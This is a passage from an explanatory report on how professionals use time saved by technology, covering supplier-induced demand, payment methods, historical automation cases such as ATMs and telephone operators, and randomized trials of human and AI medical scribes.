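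In both models, extra time is assumed to improve the service, but sometimes people just stretch the same work to fill it. In experiments reported in *The Downside of Downtime*, people who expected idle time after a task worked more slowly. This is probably a minor concern for a doctor who finishes notes at home every evening. It matters more in jobs where work comes in bursts, or where employees expect a manager to give them more work if they visibly save time.

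Discretion also affects how carefully people check AI output. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer with a long queue rationally lets more low- and medium-risk drafts through unchecked. If a tool shortens the queue, reviewers may therefore check more carefully, which uses some of the time the tool saved.

Recent English figures, though unrelated to AI, show how much hospital capacity can go into doing more for each patient. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Why isn’t hospital productivity growth bringing down the waiting list more quickly?* (2025), hospitals delivered nearly 10% more planned care in 2024–25 than the year before, while referrals rose by 1.9%. But hospitals completed only 4% more courses of care, and the list shrank from 7.5 million to 7.4 million. Trauma and orthopedics departments increased their activity by about 9% but discharged about 3% more patients.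 If the average patient had received only as much care as a year earlier, the list would have been more than a million shorter.

This resembles Hopp, Iravani and Yuen's model at national scale, but the cause is uncertain. The Institute for Fiscal Studies doubts that patients suddenly became much sicker, because a measure that gives complex procedures more weight grew at a similar rate. Care may have improved, or hospitals may have planned it less well. Hospitals also had a financial reason to do more, since part of their funding depended on the volume of activity rather than on completing patients' care. Waits also improved, and the Health Foundation's *Progress* (2026) reports that the NHS met its national target for March 2026, with 65% of waits for planned care within 18 weeks.

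### Recommending more work

A professional who sells a service often also advises the client on whether to buy it. Economists call it *supplier-induced demand* when the professional uses that position to recommend more than a well-informed client would choose. This practice differs from catching up on neglected work, but both fill freed time and can appear in the records as an extra appointment.

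Early studies tested for inducement by comparing areas, and inferred that surgeons were creating demand if people in places with more surgeons had more operations. But surgeons may settle where people already want operations. Some researchers tried to correct for this by first predicting the number of doctors from other features of each area. *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths* (Dranove and Wehner, 1994) applied this method to births, where doctors can have almost no influence on demand, and still found apparent evidence that doctors were inducing births. This was partly because women crossed into other areas to give birth, and partly because the method could not properly separate the effect of doctors on demand from the effect of demand on where doctors work.

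*Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery* (Gruber and Owings, 1994) avoided much of this difficulty. US fertility fell by 13.5% between 1970 and 1982, which reduced obstetricians' business for reasons outside their control. Cesareans paid better than normal deliveries, and their use rose more in states where fertility fell further. But the effect was small. A 10% fall in fertility was associated with a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the chance of a cesarean, so the whole decline would account for a rise of less than one point. Some mothers may also have asked for the operation.

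Other evidence on childbirth suggests that the patient's knowledge matters. Johnson and Rehavi found in *Physicians Treating Physicians* that California mothers who were themselves physicians were almost 10% less likely to have a cesarean than comparable mothers. Differences in hospital and obstetrician explained only a quarter of the gap. Frakt's summary, *Physician-mothers have lower C-section rates*, adds that physician mothers had the same risk-adjusted rates whether or not an HMO owned the hospital. An HMO is an insurer that also organizes care, so its hospitals have less to gain from extra procedures. The mothers' knowledge apparently protected them from the financial incentive to perform more cesareans.

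The study most relevant to saved time concerns dentists. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one test patient to 180 Swiss dentists with the same X-ray. He had a shallow spot of decay that should not be filled under Swiss guidelines. Fifty dentists, or 28%, recommended fillings anyway, at an average estimated cost of 535 Swiss francs. Each extra day until a dentist's next free appointment lowered the chance that the dentist recommended fillings by more than a percentage point. The number of dentists in the area made no significant difference, which suggests that the older studies also used a poor measure of spare time.

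Because all the dentists saw the same patient, differences in need cannot explain the result. But Gottschalk and colleagues did not assign the waiting times at random. Dentists who overtreat may have more open slots because patients avoid them. The experiment also covers only one man with one minor dental problem. It makes inducement credible where appointments go unfilled, but it is less relevant to a clinic with a three-month waiting list, which can fill a saved hour with people who have already asked for help.

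### What each payment method predicts

Under a *fee per service*, each additional visit or procedure brings in revenue. A clinic is therefore likely to fill saved time with billable work as long as the fee exceeds the cost of supplies and staff time. That work comes first from the waiting list. As the list runs low, clinicians are more tempted to recommend extra visits or procedures. The clinic may also bill more for the same visits, which is a separate effect because it takes no extra appointments.

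A doctor on a salary earns the same whether she sees 18 patients or 20, so her own preferences matter more. She may spend longer with patients, catch up on neglected work or go home on time. Her manager can override these choices by adding appointments, especially if the employer collects a fee for each one.

With a *fixed budget*, the employer cannot earn more by serving more people. It may shorten the waiting list if staff time was the only bottleneck, or it may leave a post empty to cover costs elsewhere. Extra funding does not reliably increase the number of patients treated, either. Brindley and colleagues studied English local health purchasers from 2014 to 2019 and found no statistically significant rise in planned treatments when hospital spending increased. A 1% increase in spending shortened the median wait for patients admitted to hospital by 0.6 days, from 10.6 weeks, but this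 change could plausibly be due to chance.

These predictions rest mainly on reasoning about incentives, since few of the studies compare payment methods directly. The methods also overlap. For example, a hospital with a fixed budget may employ salaried doctors, and the outcome then depends largely on who controls appointment scheduling.

| Payment method | Most likely use of saved time | Effect on waits | Effect on staffing | Evidence against the prediction |
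|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per service | More visits and procedures | Shorter at first, then partly offset by new demand and extra recommendations | Steady or rising while extra services are profitable | Billed services stay flat although patients are waiting |
| Salary | Longer appointments, neglected work, shorter hours | Little change unless managers add appointments | Little change at first | Visits rise without any change in the schedule |
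| Fixed budget | More patients if other costs allow; otherwise savings for the employer | Shorter only if the budget covers the other costs of each visit | Most likely to fall, often through unfilled vacancies | Staffing holds steady in a year of budget cuts |

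## What earlier technology did to service work

Trials of AI tools usually last months, but an employer may take years to decide how many people it still needs. Earlier labor-saving technology has affected service work for decades, so its long-run effects are easier to see. They are still hard to interpret, because something else always changed at the same time. In the best-known case, bank tellers, the conclusion also depends on the last year counted.

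### Bank tellers and cash machines

Cash machines took over two of bank tellers' most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. US banks began installing them in the 1970s and added them much faster from the mid-1990s. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%.

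A bank with 100 typical urban branches in 1988 would have employed 2,000 tellers. If it had grown at the average rate, by 2004 it would have had 143 branches and 1,859 tellers, 7% fewer than in 1988. The original branches would have needed 700 fewer tellers, but the new ones would have employed 559, a rebound of 80%. The bank would have needed at least 154 branches for its total number of tellers to rise, as in the Jevons paradox.

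National totals look slightly better for tellers. Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) reports that the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000. These totals cover different years from Bessen's figures and include branches outside cities. Teller jobs grew 5% over those 17 years, much more slowly than US employment as a whole.

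Econlife concludes that cash machines increased the number of tellers, but banks had another reason to open branches. States began easing limits on where banks could open branches in the early 1980s, and federal law later allowed branching nationwide (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 2001). Suppose the imaginary bank would have opened half of its 43 new branches even without cash machines. With 20 tellers per branch, it would have employed 2,430 in 2004 instead of 1,859. The machines would then have eliminated 571 jobs, although the number of tellers fell by only 141 between 1988 and 2004.

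Bessen describes the remaining tellers as handling less cash and spending more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them profitable services. The banks chose this change in the service standard, and not every customer would call it an improvement. Rising demand did not protect bank staff in general. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Where have all the tellers gone?* (1997) set out to explain why banks were cutting their payrolls despite record earnings and growing demand for their services.

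The number of tellers later fell. The University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* gives about 600,000 in 2010, and Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* gives 472,000 in 2018. That suggests a drop of roughly a fifth, though the sources may define tellers differently. Brookings reports slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, so branch closures do not explain the drop. Each branch must have needed fewer tellers, and this time banks did not open enough new branches to make up for it.

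Online and mobile banking are the most likely reason. The Check 21 Act of 2003 helped make it possible for customers to deposit checks by phone, and they could also move money and pay bills without visiting a bank. Cash machines and banking apps both automate tellers' tasks, but only cash machines could be expected to produce much of a rebound in tellers' work, because they lower the cost of running a branch and so give banks a reason to open more. Banking apps reduce customers' need to visit a branch at all.

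### Telephone operators

Before dial telephones, an operator connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. The work grew faster than the number of customers because each new subscriber might want to call any of the others, and 45,000 subscribers can form more than a billion pairs. In large cities, calls had to pass through more operators, and AT&T, which ran most of the US network, struggled to hire enough of them. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2022) cites a 1930 memo in which AT&T warned that, if growth continued at that rate, it would soon need most of the young women it considered eligible.

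The operators' job was therefore overloaded when AT&T began to automate it in 1919. Callers dialed the number themselves, and mechanical switches made the connection. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared 261 US cities that had switched to dial service by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not, all with populations of 100,000 or less in 1920. When a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

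The national totals gave little hint of this for a long time:

| Year | Bell System telephones on dial | Operators in the telephone industry | Operators at other employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | almost none | 73,000 | 2,400 |
| 1920 | almost none | 135,000 | 5,700 |
| 1930 | 32% | 182,000 | 23,000 |
| 1940 | 60% | 153,000 | 41,000 |

In 1930, with a third of AT&T's telephones already on dial, telephone companies employed 35% more operators than in 1920. Employment rose despite automatic switching because the network was growing quickly and most of it still needed operators. The Telecommunications History Group counts 250,000 women at switchboards as late as 1946. AT&T converted its last manual exchange in 1978, and Arizona State University's *Telephone Operators* puts the occupation at about 4,200 jobs in 2025.

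Americans made 21.8 billion calls in 1917 and 33.6 billion in 1937. Within ten years of switching to dial service, the average city that Feigenbaum and Gross could follow had added home telephones equal to more than half its 1919 total. AT&T could now connect customers it would have struggled to serve by hand, which is a more likely explanation than lower prices, since newspapers often reported that local rates went up when dial service began. An extra local call on a dial exchange needed no operator, so the growth in calls did not bring back the operators' jobs.

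People still had to handle long-distance calls, requests for information and emergencies. This was harder work, and AT&T gave it to more experienced staff. Young, white, American-born women made up 69% of the industry's operators in 1920 and 28% in 1940. This work protected some operators' jobs until machines could do most of it too.

The automation of telephone operation hurt women who were already operators more than those who would have become operators later. Operators in cities that switched to automatic dialing were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later than they would otherwise have been. Those over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to have any job, and operators who kept working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. The next generation of young women found work at the same rate as before, many as secretaries or in restaurants.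 Feigenbaum and Gross found that much of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, and they take this as a sign that employers created new work for the women who were now available. The recovery in young women's employment was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

### Spreadsheets and accounting

Before electronic spreadsheets appeared around 1980, anyone who changed one assumption in a budget had to recalculate by hand every figure that depended on it. A spreadsheet recalculates them at once. In the usual account, businesses then needed fewer bookkeeping clerks but hired more accountants and analysts, because faster calculation led managers to ask many more questions.

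A spreadsheet could plausibly shift work from clerks to analysts without reducing total hours. Suppose each version of a budget takes a clerk five hours of arithmetic and an analyst one hour of thought about the assumptions. A manager with 12 hours of staff time can order two versions. If a spreadsheet cuts the arithmetic to five minutes, the same 12 hours are enough for 11 versions. Arithmetic falls from ten hours to less than one, and analysis rises from two hours to 11.

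Official projections are consistent with this story but do little to confirm it. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that from 2024 to 2034 employment will fall by 3.9% in office and administrative support and rise by 5.2% in business and financial operations. These broad groups include millions of people whose work has little to do with accounts, such as customer service representatives. Among narrower occupations, the bureau expects 8.7% fewer procurement clerks and 18.5% more financial examiners, but almost no change in the number of billing and posting clerks.

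These are also forecasts, made more than forty years after the spreadsheet arrived. The Bureau assumes that technology will keep changing the economy at its historical pace, so its projections partly extend past trends and can't independently test what caused them. A proper test would track bookkeeping clerks, accountants and analysts from before 1980, using consistent definitions. Even then, new tax and financial rules could explain some of the extra accountants, and employers may have given some clerks new titles.

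Bessen found that in the three decades after the personal computer arrived, the three major occupational groups that used computers most all grew faster than the workforce as a whole. Computers therefore probably did not reduce office and professional work overall, but the figures do not show whether displaced bookkeepers got any of the new jobs. Bessen also found that pay in computer-heavy occupations rose mainly for workers who learned the new skills.

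### Housework and higher standards

A washing machine saves a housewife time without putting her out of work, so the household can use all of that time for rest, other activities or a cleaner house. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that much of the saved time went into meeting higher standards, as families with washing machines changed their clothes and sheets more often. Appliances also replaced work that husbands, children and servants used to do, such as carrying water and fuel, and left the housewife to run the machines alone.

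If washing one load takes three hours by hand and one hour with a machine, a family that goes from one load a week to three saves no time, but it has cleaner clothes, which may be worth having. A time diary would show three hours of laundry a week before and after, so judging the machine only by hours saved would miss that benefit.

Estimates of how Americans used their time support part of Cowan's argument. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, Ramey (2009) estimates that the weekly housework of women of prime working age fell by only about six hours between 1900 and 1965, although by 1965 most American homes had running water, electricity and a range of appliances. It fell by another 12 hours between 1965 and 2005, more than three times as fast.

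The timing suggests that appliances made shorter hours of housework possible but did not cause them on their own. After 1965, many more women took paid jobs, which gave them a reason to spend less time on housework. Families were also getting smaller and could buy more prepared food, so we can't tell from the estimates how much of the decline came from accepting lower standards and how much from having less housework to do.

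Some housework passed from women to men. NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* (2008), a summary of Ramey's research, reports that men spent about 13 more hours a week on housework in 2005 than in 1900, while women spent 18 fewer. Together, the average man and the average woman saved only five hours a week. Across the whole population, housework time per person rose slightly.

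These totals are a poor measure of cleanliness because they include cooking, shopping, managing the household and caring for relatives as well as cleaning. A family that moved an hour from laundry to child care would show no change in total hours. Ramey also had to piece together the early estimates from diaries kept by particular groups of people. The slow fall in hours before 1965 is good evidence that households found other uses for much of the saved time, but weaker evidence that they used it to keep their homes and clothes cleaner.

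### Electronic health records

Supporters of electronic health records expected them to save clerical time and money, and a 2009 law gave US doctors and hospitals incentives to adopt them. The software made it easy to fill in a note from a template or copy text from an earlier note. Over the following decade, notes from outpatient visits grew longer and more repetitive.

Comparisons with other countries suggest that the software was not the only cause. Stanford Medicine's *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note-taking* (2018) describes an analysis by the physicians Lance Downing, David Bates and Christopher Longhurst. They used data from Epic, which sells record systems worldwide, and found that American doctors' notes were on average four times as long as those of doctors abroad. Because both groups used Epic's software, Downing and colleagues suspected that US regulations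 caused much of the extra text.

The difference in time spent on notes is much smaller than the difference in their length. *Assessment of Electronic Health Record Use Between US and Non-US Health Systems*, led by the health policy researcher Jay Holmgren, covered 348 health systems in the United States and 23 elsewhere. American clinicians spent 40.7 minutes a day on notes, compared with 30.7 minutes for the others. If the American clinicians' notes were four times as long, they produced about three times as much text per minute. This ratio is rough because the two analyses used different samples, but such a large gap is hard to explain by faster typing.

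Templates and copying better explain why notes grew longer. In outpatient notes from 2018, templates supplied 55.9% of the text and copying another 14.7%, EHRIntelligence reports. Notes with more of either were longer and more redundant. When adding a paragraph takes one click, a doctor who worries about an audit or a lawsuit has little reason to leave it out. The next doctor then has to find the few sentences that matter. Some of the time saved on writing therefore went into more documentation per patient, which does not amount to better care.

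Rules only partly explain the length of clinical notes. US notes kept growing after the billing rules changed, according to EHRIntelligence, while organizations that cut back on tools for inserting text shortened theirs. The clinicians who shortened their notes most came from many specialties, including surgery, psychiatry and primary care, so doctors and their employers evidently have some choice about how long notes are.

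Notes also account for only ten minutes of the 31-minute daily gap in total time spent using the record. In ACEP Now's *U.S. Clinicians Spend More Time with EHR than Counterparts in Other Countries*, Holmgren said that American clinicians prescribe electronically more often, which adds to their measured time, while clinicians elsewhere may do the same job on paper. He also mentioned documentation meant to protect against malpractice claims. None of these comparisons shows whether American doctors spend more time on records than they did when records were on paper, since that would require measurements from before the change.

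Electronic records did not replace doctors, who still had to examine patients and take responsibility for their notes. The effect on supporting jobs has been mixed. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of medical transcriptionists, who type up dictated notes, to fall by 4.9% from 2024 to 2034 because of speech recognition. It expects the number of medical records specialists to grow by 7.1%, though it expects AI to moderate demand for them.

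### What the cases have in common

The theory of saved time suggests comparing these histories by whether there was unmet demand, whether people still had to do the remaining tasks, and who set the standard.

| Case | Unmet demand | Tasks left to people | Who decided the standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | Banks wanted more branches than cost and law had allowed | Sales and complicated requests, until customers could do more by phone | Banks | Large rebound, then fewer tellers |
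| Telephone operators | AT&T could not hire enough operators | Long-distance, information and emergency calls, for some decades | AT&T and its regulators | More calls, almost no operators |
| Accounting | Probably, for analysis that took too long by hand | Choosing assumptions and interpreting results | Managers, clients and regulators | Probably fewer clerks and more accountants |
| Housework | Households wanted more than they had time to do | Nearly everything except the heaviest labor | Households, under social pressure | Little time saved at first, more after 1965 |
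| Health records | Little sign that readers wanted longer notes | Examining, deciding and signing | Insurers, regulators, employers and doctors | Longer notes, no displacement of doctors |

When people want more of a service, jobs survive only if providing more of it still takes people. Unmet demand helped bank tellers for a time because each new branch needed 13 of them. It did not protect telephone operators, even though their employer had been desperate to hire more, because a new dial telephone needed an operator only for unusual calls.

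Even where people are still needed, whether technology saves them time depends partly on who sets the standard for the work. A woman who took a job in 1970 could decide to iron less, but a doctor who wants to write shorter notes may first have to satisfy an insurer, an employer and a lawyer. This may be why housework eventually shrank while American doctors' notes kept growing, though the cases differ in so many other ways that this is only a reasonable guess.

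### Why a few famous cases prove little

Five cases are too few to test such explanations. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, so five cases can't include every combination, let alone repeat any of them often enough to rule out coincidence. It is also easy to infer unmet demand after seeing that the work grew. A useful test would measure the waiting list or the neglected work before the technology arrived and predict the result.

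The cases are not a random sample either, because people retell surprising stories, like that of bank tellers, more than stories of technology reducing employment as expected. Counting every occupation avoids this problem but can hide large job losses. Bessen later found that automation eliminated only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, but he counted an occupation as surviving even if hardly anyone still worked in it. Telephone operators therefore count as survivors, although their jobs have fallen from around 200,000 to about 4,200.

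Whether a technology seems to have spared jobs or eliminated them can depend on the dates chosen. Bank teller employment looked reassuring in 2002 but had declined by 2018, and telephone operators' jobs looked safe in 1930. An optimist can end the count while a technology is still spreading, and a pessimist can extend it until a later invention has eliminated the jobs. Neither choice shows how long a rebound in employment will last, which matters a great deal to someone choosing a career.

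Feigenbaum and Gross's research on telephone operators is more convincing than the other histories because it does not rely on a single national trend. Cities switched to dial service in different years, so the economists could compare places with and without it during the same booms and recessions. Their results give a good estimate of how automatic switching affected operators and young women looking for work. They don't show how an AI scribe will affect doctors, who perform many tasks that the software does not.

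## Randomized trials of medical scribes

Before software could draft clinical notes, some hospitals hired people to write them. A scribe follows the doctor from bed to bed with a computer on wheels and types the note while the doctor examines the patient. A good scribe relieves the doctor of nearly all clerical work, so trials of human scribes provide a benchmark for software that takes over only some of it.

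### Human scribes in emergency departments

Walker, Ben-Meir and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of scribes on emergency medicine doctors' productivity and patient throughput*, randomly assigned 12 trained scribes to the shifts of 88 senior doctors at five Australian emergency departments. Doctors saw 1.13 patients an hour without a scribe and 1.31 with one, a gain of 15.9%, or about 1.4 more patients over an eight-hour shift. The median stay in the department fell from 192 to 173 minutes.

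Much of the saved time therefore went into seeing more patients, even though this did not raise the doctors' hourly pay. This is easy in an emergency department, where the next patient is usually already there. In a clinic with fixed appointments, a doctor who finishes early may have nobody to see. *Impact of a medical scribe on clinical efficiency and quality*, a study of a US internal medicine practice, found that doctors with a scribe completed their records sooner but saw no more patients per session after adjustment for the study's design.

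Besides writing notes, the Australian scribes booked beds, chased delayed tests, got specialists on the phone and printed referral letters. Software that only drafts notes would probably free less time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of AI scribes, includes one small pilot that directly compared AI and human scribes. Doctors spent 4.3 minutes in each adult patient's notes when they had an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes when they had a human one.

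A human scribe adds a salary, however. Walker and colleagues estimated that each hour with a scribe saved $24.75 of doctors' time and cost about $25.50 in wages and training. The hospital had a net gain of $26 an hour only because patients left their cubicles sooner.

The trial did not measure unpaid overtime, so if doctors without a scribe stayed late to finish their notes, it missed some of the benefit. On the other hand, the doctors had volunteered and knew what the researchers were testing, which may have led them to work faster on scribed shifts. At one hospital, the observation unit no longer needed its intern when a scribe worked there, so the intern went to see new patients elsewhere in the department.

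### From conversation to signed note

With an AI scribe, the doctor asks the patient's permission and starts a recording on a phone or computer. Speech recognition turns the conversation into text, and a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, rewrites the text as a structured note. The model has to leave out small talk and group related details. Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of a patient who reports chest pain, tells a story about a grandchild's soccer game, and only then mentions being short of breath. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* notes that the draft can need considerable manual editing.

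Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, timed these steps in a Toronto laboratory fitted out as a clinic. Nine family doctors each saw four people playing patients, two with an AI scribe and two without. Cameras recorded what the doctors did until they had saved the note. Documentation time, which was almost all typing, fell 69%, from 329 to 100 seconds a visit. But the whole visit shortened only from 923 to 861 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

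Subtracting the averages shows roughly where the 228 seconds of typing went:

| Use of the time | Seconds per visit |
|---|---|
| Shorter visit | 62 |
| After the conversation: waiting for the draft, reading it and moving it into the record | 90 |
| During the conversation: talking or examining without typing | 76 |

The 69% figure accurately measures typing but leaves out the work that the AI created. After the conversation ended, doctors using the scribe spent 209 seconds at the computer, compared with 155 seconds without it.

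Typing by hand also looked slower in the laboratory than it usually is, because the doctors could not use the shortcuts that insert standard text. They used the scribe on their second and fourth patients, so some of the difference may come from practice or from the cases themselves. The AI was at a disadvantage too, because the scribes did not connect to the record system and doctors had to copy each note across.

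The saving was much smaller with real patients in Singapore. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers timed nine clinicians over 169 consultations. Documentation time fell by 15%, from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient. Clinicians made eye contact with the patient for 77% of the consultation, up from 70%. Total time per patient, including preparation and finishing the note, was 13.7 minutes without the scribe and 13.2 with it, again with no clear difference. The study was not randomized, but its observers could see work that a record system doesn't log. In both places, doctors seem to have used part of the time saved to pay more attention to the patient.

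### The UCLA trial

The first randomized trials of AI scribes appeared together in late 2025. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly divided 238 physicians from 14 specialties into three groups. One group got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another got a rival product, Nabla, and the third carried on as before. The trial ran from November 4, 2024 to January 3, 2025.

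| Outcome, compared with the control group | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which doctors used it | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Time in notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Mini-Z score for stress and burnout (10–50, higher is better) | +2.83 (1.28 to 4.37) | +2.69 (1.14 to 4.23) |
| Task load (0–400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0–4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

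The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals. Only Nabla clearly reduced note-writing time, and the reduction was small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average note took Nabla users 4 minutes 30 seconds before the trial and 3 minutes 49 seconds during it, a fall of 41 seconds. The control group's notes also got 18 seconds faster without AI, so Nabla's net saving was about 23 seconds a note. Without a control group, the estimated saving would have been almost twice as large. For a doctor with 20 visits a day, the net saving adds up to less than eight minutes.

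Doctors left Nabla off in most visits, which explains some of the gap between its 9.5% average saving and the 69% found in the Toronto laboratory study. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where doctors used it, the saving in those visits was about 32%, still less than half of the laboratory result. Using it in every visit might not save 32% overall, since doctors presumably turned it on where they expected it to help.

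On a five-point scale of how often the drafts contained clinically significant inaccuracies, doctors gave DAX an average of 2.7 and Nabla 2.8, both close to "occasionally". The most common errors were omissions and wrong pronouns, and the researchers recorded one mild safety event. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong pronouns because the doctor has to remember what the patient said. Doctors will therefore have to do some checking as long as drafts leave things out.

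The doctors in the trial were probably more eager than average to use a scribe. *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, the trial's preprint, reports that the researchers recruited them through referrals from department heads and emails to staff. The results may not hold for doctors who would rather not use a scribe.

### The two-state trial

Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report a 24-week trial of a third product, Abridge, at the University of Wisconsin's health system. It covered 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at clinics in two states. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but the researchers randomize when. Three groups started at different times, and those still waiting were compared with those who had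 begun. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* says that giving the software to everyone at once was impractical for the health system, which had bought the licenses regardless of the trial.

Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes with the scribe (confidence interval 10 to 33 minutes). Heavier use may partly explain why the saving was larger than at UCLA, since the median clinician used the scribe for about 71% of notes once it was available. But the products, clinicians and ways of measuring time also differed.

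The evidence that clinicians worked less in the evening is weaker. The first estimate was half an hour less work a day outside scheduled hours. When Afshar and Baumann removed the top 3% of observations, the reduction fell to about 11 minutes (0.19 hours) and was no longer statistically significant. They had converted each clinician's time to an eight-hour day, which can produce extreme values. For example, a doctor who holds a two-hour clinic and then spends one hour on records that evening would count as doing four hours of evening work. The estimate of time saved on notes hardly changed when they removed its outliers, so it is much more trustworthy.

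The trial's burnout score, which combined exhaustion and disengagement from other people, fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Without the scribe, 56% of clinicians had high work exhaustion, compared with 35% with it. Professional fulfillment rose by 0.14 points, which was below the trial's threshold for a meaningful improvement.

### Trials published in 2026

Later trials have mostly compared one AI scribe with another. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Duke University in which 160 clinicians each tried two products in random order. One product saved about three minutes a day more than the other. Burnout scores fell with both, and after-hours time in the record system was largely unaffected. These results could help a hospital choose between products, but the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of the fall in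 burnout either scribe caused. The emergency medicine review describes a similar but much smaller comparison, in which 18 doctors completed both phases.

### Why doctors can feel better after saving so little time

DAX users at UCLA saved almost no time, yet their exhaustion and task load improved at least as much as those of Nabla users. The DAX users' improvement probably did not come from saving time.

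A scribe could make a visit less tiring without making it shorter. A doctor who writes her own notes has to listen, decide what matters, and either type it or remember it until the patient leaves. If a scribe drafts the note, she can give the conversation her full attention and has less to recall afterward. The extra eye contact in Singapore fits this explanation. So do Afshar and Baumann's interviews, in which ten participants described a lower mental load and more focus on the patient. Checking is tiring too, particularly when a mistake is hard to spot in a fluent draft, but on balance the doctors in these trials seem to have found it easier than writing.

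The other explanation is that doctors overstated the benefits in the surveys. All of them knew whether they had an AI scribe, and many had volunteered in the hope of getting one. Those who got it expected to feel better, while those in the control group may have been disappointed. Doctors who wanted to keep the software also had a reason to rate it well. Nearly all of Afshar and Baumann's interviewees said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if they lost it. Randomization doesn't correct for this bias, because it arises after doctors learn their group.

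Doctors can misjudge their own time. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one medical group, most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic. The software log showed an average of 13.6 minutes less note-writing a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, and that average covered only the most frequent users. The pilot found no significant change in burnout.

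A meta-analysis by Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, does not settle the matter. It finds that AI documentation roughly halves the odds of burnout, but that figure comes from three before-and-after studies. One of them, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% of clinicians within 30 days, but it had no control group to show how much of the fall would have happened anyway. The pooled fall in exhaustion, 0.35 points, includes both randomized trials, but also a study of AI that drafts replies to patients' messages, which is not a scribe. Gong and colleagues give the two-state trial a lower rating for its unblinded self-reports but rate the UCLA trial as having a low risk of bias, although its doctors also knew which group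 they were in.

AI scribes probably do make clinical work less exhausting, since two randomized trials of three products found effects in the same direction and there is a plausible reason for them. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Counting resignations, sick days or requests for shorter hours would be a better test than asking doctors how they feel, because they want to keep the tool and that may bias their answers.

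### What a trial of a few months misses

None of these studies measured every part of the accounting of saved hours:

| Study | Time saved on notes | Shorter working hours | More clients served | Time per client | Checking drafts | Staff hours cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues (human scribes) | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (UCLA) | Yes | No | No | No | Not separately | No |
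| Afshar and Baumann | Yes | After-hours work only | No | No | Not separately | No |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Yes, between products | After-hours record use only | No | No | Not separately | No |
| Murray and colleagues (simulation) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, with other work after the visit | No |
| Tan and Heng (not randomized) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not separately | No |

The randomized AI trials established that some products save time on notes, but they could not track how clinicians used most of that time. Even 22 minutes a day is hard to turn into extra visits. The clinicians in the two-state trial saw a median of 50 patients a week, or ten a day over five days, so the saving comes to about two minutes per patient, which is too short to see another one. To fit in another visit, a manager would have to shorten every appointment or add one at the end of the day, and patients may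 have booked the existing slots weeks before the trial began. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote an editorial on the two trials, warned in a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *Karandeep Singh* that health systems expecting scribes to pay for themselves through additional visits may be disappointed.

A longer trial of the same design would still miss some effects, because doctors in the same clinic share a waiting list and a manager. If scribes shorten the wait and more patients come, they may book with doctors in either group. If the manager decides not to replace a doctor who retires, both groups absorb the work. Comparing the groups would then show little or no difference, even though the scribe had changed the whole clinic. To detect such changes, researchers would have to randomize entire clinics and follow them through at least one annual budget. That is difficult once employers have decided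 to buy scribes. UCLA planned to give its chosen scribe to the whole health system within months of the trial, according to MedPath's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*. A stepped-wedge trial also ends with no control group.

The clearest sign of displacement in Wisconsin came after the trial, among human scribes rather than doctors. The health system had been paying for virtual scribes, who write notes remotely. As it extended the AI scribe to 556 clinicians, the number of clinicians using virtual scribes fell from 250 to 35, and spending on those scribes fell by $4.4 million.

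## What happened where AI scribes were put into use

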